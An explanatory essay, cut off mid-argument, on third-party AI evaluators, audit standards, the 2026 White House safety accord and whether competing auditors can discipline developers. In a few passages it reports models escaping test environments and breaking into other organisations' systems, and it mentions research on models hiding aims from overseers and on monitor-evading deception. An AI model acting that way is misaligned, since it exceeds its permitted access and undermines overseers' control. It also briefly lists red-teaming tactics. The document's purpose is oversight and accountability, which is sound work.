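# Third-party AI auditors and red teamers: can a market of evaluators be trusted without a public reference standard?

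## Who tests AI developers from outside, and what they are asked to confirm

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that examine an AI system or the company that built it. Some measure what a model can do, while others attack it, check the developer's records or issue certificates. Their best-known work concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. These companies also test their own models. The case for outside evaluators is that a company has a reason to be lenient when it grades its own product.

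Outside testing of AI developers is new. The first report on the public list of METR, a non-profit research group and one of the earliest evaluators, dates from March 2023. Evaluators nearly always need something from the company they examine, whether a fee, free use of the model or permission to see it before release. People disagree about how far to trust findings made under these conditions.

### Five activities and one claim

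People in the field use "evaluation", "red teaming" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. But the activities differ, and so does how much each should reassure a reader. Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help an attacker break into computer networks.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. To measure tendency, a tester might send the model five hundred requests for help breaking into a computer network, worded as a criminal might write them, and count the refusals. To measure ability, the tester would switch the refusals off, give the model a practice network to attack and record how far it gets. A careful tester measures both, because a model that refuses almost every request can still be very capable of breaking in once somebody finds a wording it doesn't refuse. Both tests produce a score, and someone still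 has to decide what score is good enough.

Red teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people or programs acting as attackers or misusers. Red teamers pose as security students, break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, change languages, or use another AI model to generate thousands of variations overnight. They give the developer a list of the attacks that worked, with enough detail to repeat them. If the list is empty, the developer knows only that this team found nothing in the days it had.

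An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated claims or criteria, ending in an opinion that others can rely on. An auditor may never prompt the model herself. She would ask for the logs behind the developer's refusal figures, check that the tested version is the one on sale, follow up on what the company did about weaknesses that red teamers reported, and find out whether anyone monitors the filter meant to catch attackers in live use. An audit is only as strict as its criteria. If the developer's written criterion is that the model refuses most attackers' requests, an honest auditor can confirm it for a model that helps one attacker in three.

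Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Desai (2026), the head of the assurance firm Schellman, describes a recent example in the opinion article *Schellman CEO*. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and the firm AIUC have begun to offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security. The package includes quarterly technical tests. A buyer who sees the certificate knows that the product met AIUC-1, but has to read the standard to find out what that implies about whether the product will help an attacker.

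Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent and impartial enough to do a given kind of work. An accreditation body would examine the evaluator's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, but would not need to examine the model. An accredited evaluator can therefore issue a valid certificate for a model that no one has tried to attack, if the standard does not require such testing.

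### The kinds of evaluator

The research groups, mostly non-profit, do the most public technical work. METR measures how much a model can accomplish on its own. Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from its overseers. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave and publishes what it finds with them. These groups usually deliver a technical report that describes the method and its weaknesses.

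Some of this work now examines the company rather than the finished model. During 2026 METR ran two rounds of what it calls risk assessment exercises, and it also reviews the risk assessments that developers write about themselves. Its current proposal, on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, has three parts. The first covers the developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. The second covers whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and the third covers how much automation is speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders cannot settle these questions with access to the public product alone.

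Governments also run their own testing institutes, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Their staff can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private groups lack. They typically give their full findings to the developer and to officials, and publish a shorter version or nothing. Governments can also keep their criteria secret. In August 2026 the White House went over a pre-release vetting framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it had no plans to share the details beyond a select group of companies.

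Commercial red-teaming firms attack AI models for paying clients. Irregular specialises in testing models' offensive cybersecurity capabilities, Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete to break models, and Haize Labs automates the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The firms report the weaknesses they find confidentially to the client, and the public sees at most the client's summary.

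Assurance firms such as Schellman come from accounting and information security, and large accounting firms such as PwC have entered the same business. These firms issue a signed opinion or a certificate, with a statement of what they examined. Desai fairly observes that technical testers understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, that assurance firms know governance, internal controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies anyone to assess every part of an AI system.

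### The course of an engagement

The developer usually picks the evaluator, and before work begins the two sign a contract that settles which model and which risks the work covers, how long it lasts, who pays, what stays confidential and who may publish what. The scope matters a good deal for the claim about network intrusion. If the contract covers only requests typed into a chat window, the evaluator will have nothing to report about the same model working as an agent with a web browser and a command line. Commercial firms charge a fee. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among others, have given it access and tokens (the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model).

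Next the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, often in a version that customers cannot yet use. The evaluator may get only the access a customer would have, or may also get internal documents, interviews with staff or a version without the safety filters. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time. METR's published list suggests how much evaluators depend on the developer's consent. Of fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The three marked as having no company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run them. An evaluator can also test a closed model after release, as any customer could, but before release it needs the developer to provide access.

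To test the model, the evaluator then connects it to a harness (software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries) and spends time on elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. In the intrusion case, the evaluator would run the model against practice networks many times and read the transcripts, because an attack may have failed due to a broken tool rather than a weak model. A sensible evaluator tells the developer about serious weaknesses immediately, so that the developer can fix them before launch.

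The developer generally sees a draft of the evaluator's report before anyone else. It has good reasons to want this, since it can correct mistakes, protect trade secrets and remove details that an attacker could use as instructions. But it can also pressure the evaluator. Desai imagines a tester who finds a serious security vulnerability in a frontier model and a developer who disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. She regards this moment as the real test of the tester's independence.

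If an outside evaluator's results are published, they appear either in the developer's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, or in the evaluator's own report. METR, for example, publishes its own reports. The developer controls how much of the evaluator's work appears in a system card and how it is worded, so readers may see a single paragraph in place of a long report with many reservations.

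### The White House accord

These arrangements began as private agreements between developers and evaluators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies made outside assessment part of a national commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

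The signing followed a bad summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects these disclosures with the accord's wording on models that hack. The text itself takes up one page, with a second for the signatures. In Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

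1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how far it pursues what its developer intends) during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
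4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes problems.

The accord has no legal force, although some US states have passed their own frontier AI laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text allows for later laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as formalized industry self-regulation. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start".

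The September text contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, though Semafor still described the accord as nonbinding in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the White House's statement, which names SpaceX in place of xAI, another Elon Musk company that signed in September. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

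Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards for the controls have to exist, and since the standards are internal, each company will write its own. Several of the six have already published safety frameworks, so the auditors need not start from nothing. Still, an auditor with few criteria to apply in January could easily end up helping to write them. Desai describes nearly the same case, arguing that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny when it assesses controls it helped to design.

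Her main complaint is that the signatories promised independent assessment without defining who qualifies to carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different work. One company could hire a research group to spend a month testing whether its model can break into practice networks. Another could hire an accounting firm to confirm that a monitoring procedure exists and that a manager signs it off every week. Both companies would have kept the promise, and a customer who heard only that each model had passed an independent assessment would not know which kind it was. No definition in the accord excludes an evaluator that earns most of its income from the company it assesses.

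The signatories named subjects to test, such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and left the rest for later. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. So for now, the companies set the pass mark (the measured value at which a system counts as acceptable or unacceptable) for their own models.

Desai has a commercial interest here because Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, as both she and *Fortune*, which published the article, disclose. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. An established assurance firm could probably meet these requirements more easily than a small research group. This is a reason to be cautious about the remedies, but a much weaker reason to doubt the gap, which anyone can check against a one-page text.

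Two arguments lead to opposite expectations about what will fill that gap.

On one view, evaluators that compete for reputation can discipline developers without waiting for a government to act. An evaluator that approves a dangerous model loses the trust that made its approval valuable, so a developer that wants the public to believe its claims must choose a strict evaluator.

On the opposing view, whoever writes the standard decides which models pass by choosing the tests and pass marks. Without a public reference standard (published criteria, test procedures and pass marks set by a body accountable to the public), evaluators will compete to please the developers that choose them, and outsiders will have nothing to check the evaluators' results against.

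## What counts as a public reference standard

Both arguments depend on what "standard" means, and people in the field use the word loosely. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, quotes the formal definition from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. They define a standard as a document, written by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A glossary of AI terms or a set of rules for keeping minutes of safety meetings can meet this definition, but neither would help a customer judge whether an evaluator was right to pass a particular model.

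A public reference standard would help because anyone could use its criteria, test procedures and pass marks to check an evaluator's result. None of the main documents now used for AI fully qualifies, and they fall short in different ways.

### What a standard can fix

A standard can specify what evaluators measure, how they measure it, what result is good enough, and who is qualified to measure it. For example, the developer discussed earlier announces that its new model will not help an attacker break into computer networks.

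"Break into" could mean exploiting a known flaw in an old web server, or taking over a company's whole network undetected. A model might manage one and not the other, so a standard has to specify which it means, and whether the test measures the model's ability or its willingness.

The procedure covers the tasks, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the scoring. Scoring alone can change the result completely. Suppose that the test has fifty break-in tasks and that the model has a one-in-five chance of success each time it tries any of them. An evaluator who reports the average success rate will get about 20%. One who allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt works will get about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or roughly 11%. One who demands success in at least three attempts out of five will get about 6%. All of them are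 honest, and all of them have tested the same model. (The 89% is probably the most relevant to a patient attacker, who can retry for almost nothing.)

If an acceptable model may solve at most a quarter of the tasks, this model passes comfortably on the average and fails badly on the best of ten. The pass mark therefore means nothing until someone has specified the procedure. A procedure without a pass mark is not much more useful, because readers can't tell whether the score should worry them. The standard also has to settle how to treat results close to the pass mark, since scores vary by chance. With fifty tasks and one attempt at each, a model whose true rate is 20% will usually score between 10% and 30%.

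Fitness covers both skill and independence. Skill is especially important in tests for dangerous abilities, because an unskilled tester tends to get a low score from a capable model, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Three meanings of "public"

People call a standard public because anyone can read it, because a body that answers to the public wrote it, or because outsiders can challenge it. A standard can be public in one of these ways but not the others. The White House's framework for vetting frontier models comes from an elected government, but the public cannot read it. Anyone can read AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, but the evaluators' own association issued it, and no legislature can make the association tighten it.

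A standard can be public while its test questions stay secret. An examination board, for example, can publish its syllabus and marking scheme but withhold the questions until the exam. AI evaluators have more reason for secrecy than examiners do, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones, and because a good question about biological weapons may itself be hazardous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises a similar proposal from its Canadian counterpart in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would state their purpose and methods openly and withhold only sensitive material, such as hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks.

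Here, a body is accountable if a public authority can replace its members, overrule them or make them explain themselves. Consensus is a weaker condition, since all the participants may come from the industry concerned.

Outsiders may want to challenge a draft of the standard or a result that an evaluator reached under it. To challenge a result, they need to know how the evaluator reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for this information. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

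The same researchers scored twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much each disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but very badly on access and resources (0.35), and worst on how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that said it had not been reviewed and explained why would earn full marks for that entry. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, and reporting may have improved since.

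An audit card would show how each evaluator had handled the four components, but it would not standardize any of them. Government institutes have not agreed on such a form. AISI reported that attendees at one of their meetings thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible the templates should be.

### Traceability, from shop scales to AI models

A customer who buys 500 grams of cheese does not have to take the shopkeeper's scale on trust, because an inspector has checked it with test weights. A laboratory compared those weights with more accurate ones, which a national measurement institute had compared with its own reference for the kilogram. In the United States, that institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A measurement is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons like this links it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty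 for each comparison. The uncertainties accumulate along the chain, so the shop scale is much less exact than the national reference, but inspectors know roughly by how much.

Weights-and-measures law, rather than traceability, sets how large an error the shopkeeper is allowed. It also determines who may inspect. So the customer has all four components: a defined quantity, a way to measure it, a legal tolerance and an authorised inspector.

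AI evaluation has no equivalent of the kilogram, but *Best Practice* recommends a check that is a little like calibration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed this guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guide warns that a model may run in a degraded state, for example because the company hosting it has compressed it to save money. It therefore advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a broken set-up, but when the developer's score is the reference, it comes from the party whose claims the evaluator is supposed to check.

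Octane ratings may be a better model than mass. A fuel's octane number is defined by the test that produces it. Laboratories burn the fuel in a standard engine and compare its knocking with that of blends of two reference fuels, one defined as 100 and the other as 0. A laboratory can check its engine by burning a fuel whose number it knows.

A public laboratory could do much the same for AI. It would take a model with published weights, which never change, run it through a specified harness and set of tasks, and publish the score with its uncertainty. Any evaluator could then run the same model on its own equipment. If an evaluator got 12% and the laboratory had got 30%, the evaluator would know that something was wrong with its tools or prompts, and any low score it gave a new model would also be suspect.

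This would work less well than it does for fuel. Test tasks stop being useful when they leak into training data or become so easy that every good model solves them. The network's guide also distinguishes between scoring, which should be the same for every model, and prompts and settings, which may have to differ because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. An evaluator who reproduced the reference score would therefore have shown that its test setup worked, but not that it had elicited a newer model's best performance.

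NIST may be building part of such a reference. *NIST Just Took a Major Step Toward Trustworthy AI*, a post on the iQuasar community site, describes AITE, a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme was expected to begin in August 2026. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, but not cyberattacks, and more are to follow.

### Standards for companies and their auditors

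The certificates companies display most often cover how they run themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that issue 42001 certificates, including their competence, impartiality and conduct of audits. National accreditation bodies examine those firms. Schellman was the first to be accredited for 42001 by ANAB, an American accreditation board.

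Of the four components, the two ISO/IEC documents thoroughly cover who is fit to measure. But a management-system certificate is little evidence of what a model does. A car factory can hold a quality-management certificate even if nobody has ever crash-tested its cars. In the network-intrusion case, the auditor would confirm that the developer had a procedure for assessing the risk, that staff had followed it and that managers had reviewed the outcome. If the managers saw evidence that the model could break into networks, but followed the procedure and decided to release it anyway, the company could keep its certificate. Certificates normally run for three years with yearly checks, and a frontier developer will release many models in that time.

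Auditors should still look at more than models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should examine the whole company, because an audit of one well-behaved product can mislead. The same company may be running a riskier version internally or protecting its model weights poorly. The paper also calls for tests of the company's systems, which 42001 does not provide.

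AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, does include tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that contributed to it, says it covers security, safety, reliability, data privacy, accountability and societal impact. Certification requires quarterly red teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. The tests check the deployed agent for failures such as invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads.

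Pairing AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination makes sense, because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 adds the behaviour of the product. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. In *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit*, Fieldguide (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. It adds that AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and that a pass from twelve months ago reveals very little about the system in use today. Fieldguide is a satisfied customer, but its last point counts against any certificate that rests on a single test.

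AIUC-1 is not a public reference standard in the sense used here, although Desai, Schellman's chief executive, has called it "the reference standard for AI agents". That description is defensible for agents, because the document specifies what to examine and part of how to examine it, and there must be a pass threshold somewhere, since an agent either gets the certificate or does not. But the standard was developed by a private firm, AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company), with a consortium of companies and universities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps customers fix gaps before certification and then runs the technical tests, and the evidence is independently audited afterwards. The certificate also covers a business product, not the frontier model inside it, so an agent that never leaks customer data may still run on a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

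AEF-1 comes closer to frontier models, but it deals with the terms on which evaluators work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations whose launch Transluce announced in *AI Evaluator Forum*. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result. It also covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, the scope of the work, and any limits on access and publication. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 in arguing that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods, metrics and criteria for success. That freedom protects evaluators from developers who want to dictate an easy test, but it also means that two evaluators can comply with AEF-1 and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

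AEF-1 also does not settle who has the skill to evaluate a frontier model. The European Union was still working on that question in summer 2026. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

### Standards for testing

NIST is drafting a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). According to NIST's *Outline* (2025), the standard will define these terms and provide a framework for choosing among methods. Testing, for instance, means determining a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, while validation means checking whether a system suits its intended use. The definitions matter because people often report a loose exploration as a "test". But NIST says the document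 will not be specific or technical, because the field is developing too rapidly.

The draft is public in all three ways, at least at first. NIST, a government agency, is writing it, anyone can read the outline, and the agency invited comments for the public record. NIST then plans to hand the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC work on AI. If the committee adopts the proposal, NIST expects to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

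Lane quotes NIST's observation that relatively few AI projects at the joint ISO and IEC committees, which would take over, have focused on measurement. The AI Standards Hub records that one of their specifications, on evaluating AI quality, "does not state exact metrics and thresholds" because these vary with the system.

The network's *Best Practice* is the best of these documents on the details of running a test. It tells evaluators to write down why they are testing and what they want to measure before they begin, and then to check that the chosen test measures it. They should also develop their prompts on different tasks from the ones they report results on. An evaluator with 200 break-in tasks might use four for a first look, about 145 to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 50 or so, unseen until then, for the final score. Otherwise the evaluator may tune the prompts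 to the same tasks that produce the score.

Other instructions deal with problems that a score alone would hide. Evaluators should record the model version, the hosting company, and whether the safeguards were on. If another AI model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. They should also read transcripts for signs that the tested model found the answers online or mentioned being in a test. Two evaluators who followed the guide could still get different scores, but they would have the records to find out why.

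The guide covers only automated tests that others have already built, mostly tests of capability. It explicitly excludes red teaming, tests of what a model tends to do, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. The network plans to address agents next.

### How deeply an auditor has looked

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, which none of these documents covers. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

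| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Would probably miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, safeguards removed on request | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
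| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and people | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

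The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, and it describes its own cost figures as loose estimates. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, so some of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits, though they also know better than most what an auditor can miss.

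The level describes the audit, so a higher level does not mean a safer model. As the paper points out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-3 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's filters stop hardly any attackers, while a three-week AAL-1 audit of a rival finds nothing alarming. The rival would then have the better result on the evidence so far, despite its lower level. Companies will be tempted to advertise the level alone, so buyers should also ask what the audit concluded.

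At AAL-2 and above, auditors should also be accredited. But no accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors existed when the paper appeared, and the paper recommends creating one.

### The missing pass mark

The table below sets out what each document fixes.

| Document | What is measured | How | Pass mark | Who is fit | In what sense public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluator decides | Evaluator decides | None | Partly: independence and disclosure | Published; evaluators' own association |
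| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AI agents and company controls | Partly: regular adversarial tests | For the agent's certificate only | Authorised auditors; accountants for SOC 2 | Published; private authors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | No model tests | For the management system only | Left to 42006 | On sale; national standards bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence and conduct of certifiers | How to audit a management system | None for models | Yes, for 42001 certifiers | On sale; national standards bodies |
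| NIST draft on testing | Terms and concepts | General framework | None | No | Published; public agency; open to comment |
| Network's *Best Practice* | Evaluator decides, within guidance | Yes, for automated tests | None | No | Published; government institutes |
| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Four broad kinds of risk | Depth of access and checking | None | Partly, by level | Published; researchers' proposal |

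Evaluators have partial guidance on what to measure, good guidance on how to run some kinds of test, and the beginnings of rules on independence. But no document in the table states how capable, or how badly behaved, a frontier model may be before it counts as unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues also found no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

In several cases the omission is deliberate. NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for detailed prescriptions, and the network put the interpretation of results out of scope. These are reasonable grounds, since a bad number in an official document could do harm for years. The closest the institutes' recent work comes to a pass mark is advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, summarised by AISI. It says that evaluators with limited resources should first settle which decision their work will inform and what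 results would change the next step. A result that would change the decision is effectively a pass mark, but each evaluator would set it separately, perhaps with the client present.

Newer government work has not produced a public reference standard. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government tests frontier models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The framework may well contain pass marks, but its criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot check results against them.

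Developers have their own thresholds. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI and pointed to reports the Forum had already written, including one on thresholds. An evaluator who wants to tell the public that a frontier model is safe enough must therefore use the developer's threshold or set her own.

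## The argument that competing evaluators can discipline developers

The missing pass mark would matter less if buyers could apply their own. No public body decides how good a restaurant's food must be, but diners read the critics, and a restaurant with bad enough reviews closes. Supporters of market discipline hope that AI evaluators can do for frontier developers what critics do for restaurants. Their argument runs as follows:

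1. Outsiders whose decisions matter to a developer (customers, insurers, investors and governments) want to know how safe its systems are.
2. Evaluators can find out.
3. An evaluator that gave a false report would lose its good name and then its business, so evaluators report honestly.
4. A bad report costs the developer sales, investment or affordable insurance.
5. Developers therefore make their systems safer.

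Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, make the fullest version of this argument. They argue that without audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. The result is adverse selection, in which worse sellers drive out better ones because buyers cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a licence for a model costs a careless developer $50 to provide and a careful one $85. Buyers would pay $60 for a model they knew was made carelessly and $100 for one they knew was made carefully. If they can't tell which is which, and half the models on sale are of each kind, they will pay about $80. The careful developer loses $5 on every licence, so it cuts its precautions or leaves the market. Buyers come to expect carelessness, and the price drops to $60. An audit costing $5 a licence would let the careful developer charge $100 and make a $10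 profit on each.

Audits can make precautions profitable only if buyers will pay more for a careful model than the precautions cost. If buyers would pay just $10 extra, no audit will make the extra $35 of precautions profitable. This could easily happen with network intrusion, because the hospital whose network an attacker breaks into is rarely the customer who chose the model.

Brundage and colleagues do not expect the market to be enough on its own, so they want private auditors to work under public oversight, with governments setting minimum requirements for independence and competence and punishing negligent audits. They also want wide participation, because if only a few developers volunteered for audits, those developers would bear costs that their rivals avoid. Even a developer with excellent audit reports could lose customers after a rival's disaster. Brundage and colleagues cite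 the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years.

### Demand from insurers and buyers

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they ought to read an evaluator's report more closely than anyone. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to open up two insurance markets, one for developers and one for businesses that build on their models. Insurers could then offer better terms to businesses that had chosen an audited model.

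So far, many insurers have been excluding AI risks from their policies, which leaves them no reason to pay anyone to measure those risks. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard forms, effective January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a market split over what to cover, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

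The retreat may be temporary. The law firm Fenwick points out that cyberattacks were once a "silent" exposure under policies written for other risks, before insurers introduced exclusions and then separate cyber policies. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers will want to know which models are riskier. At present they seem to ask more about the customer's own precautions. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, one interviewee, Leledakis, could not confirm that insurers yet treated a customer's AI governance as a standardised or decisive criterion, but he did see them looking for stronger authentication and call-back checks against deepfake fraud. A report on whether a frontier model can break into networks has little bearing on those precautions.

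Better information would not make every risk insurable either. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Many frontier evaluators worry most about catastrophes, and insurers might refuse to cover those even after a perfect audit.

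Some proposals would create the demand deliberately. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) recommends four policy interventions to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. With the developers' own money at stake, the mutual would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Dattani works for AIUC, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard, and AIUC stands to gain if insurance and standards become linked. But the plan would at least give developers a financial reason to want strict findings about their rivals.

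Procurement provides little more evidence of demand. Brundage and colleagues think that audits could help a developer win contracts, and they recommend that governments require audits when buying AI, most strictly for uses such as health and defence. The recommendation suggests that few governments do so yet. Governments do want to know what evaluations find. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and since November 2023 it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. But findings shared privately with officials and the developer cannot influence customers' choices.

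### What evaluators can find out

Outside evaluators have done most of their testing before release, through an external interface much like a customer's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such testing gives limited scrutiny of risks inside the company. During internal testing, for example, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who had seen only the finished product would have had little chance of foreseeing this. The paper therefore recommends embedding evaluators in the company and giving them nearly the same access as employees. METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026.

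Evaluators are also short of time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) criticises their "razor-thin" deadlines and questions how strong findings can be under such conditions.

These shortages weaken favourable reports more than unfavourable ones, since a hurried evaluator may have missed a dangerous ability. The market argument depends on favourable reports being reliable too, because a careful developer can charge more only if such a report distinguishes it from less careful ones.

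### What a good name can secure

The usual reason for trusting a certifier (anyone who vouches for the quality of other people's products) is that it expects to stay in business, and selling one false report would risk the income from all later ones. The law professor Jonathan Barnett sets out this reasoning in *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012), then explains why certifiers often fail anyway.

How well the threat works depends on the odds. Let G be what an evaluator gains by being lenient once, perhaps by keeping a large client that would otherwise go to a softer competitor. Let V be the value of its future business, p the chance that the overlooked danger leads to a visible failure, and q the chance that the public then blames the evaluator and deserts it. Leniency pays whenever

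G > p × q × V

Suppose G is $1 million and V is $20 million. If failure and blame are both certain, the lenient evaluator gains $1 million and loses $20 million. If the failure has a 1% chance of happening and the public has a 50% chance of tracing it to the evaluator, the expected loss is only $100,000. If the failure would also happen five years from now, and the evaluator discounts future income at 10% a year, that loss is worth about $62,000 today.

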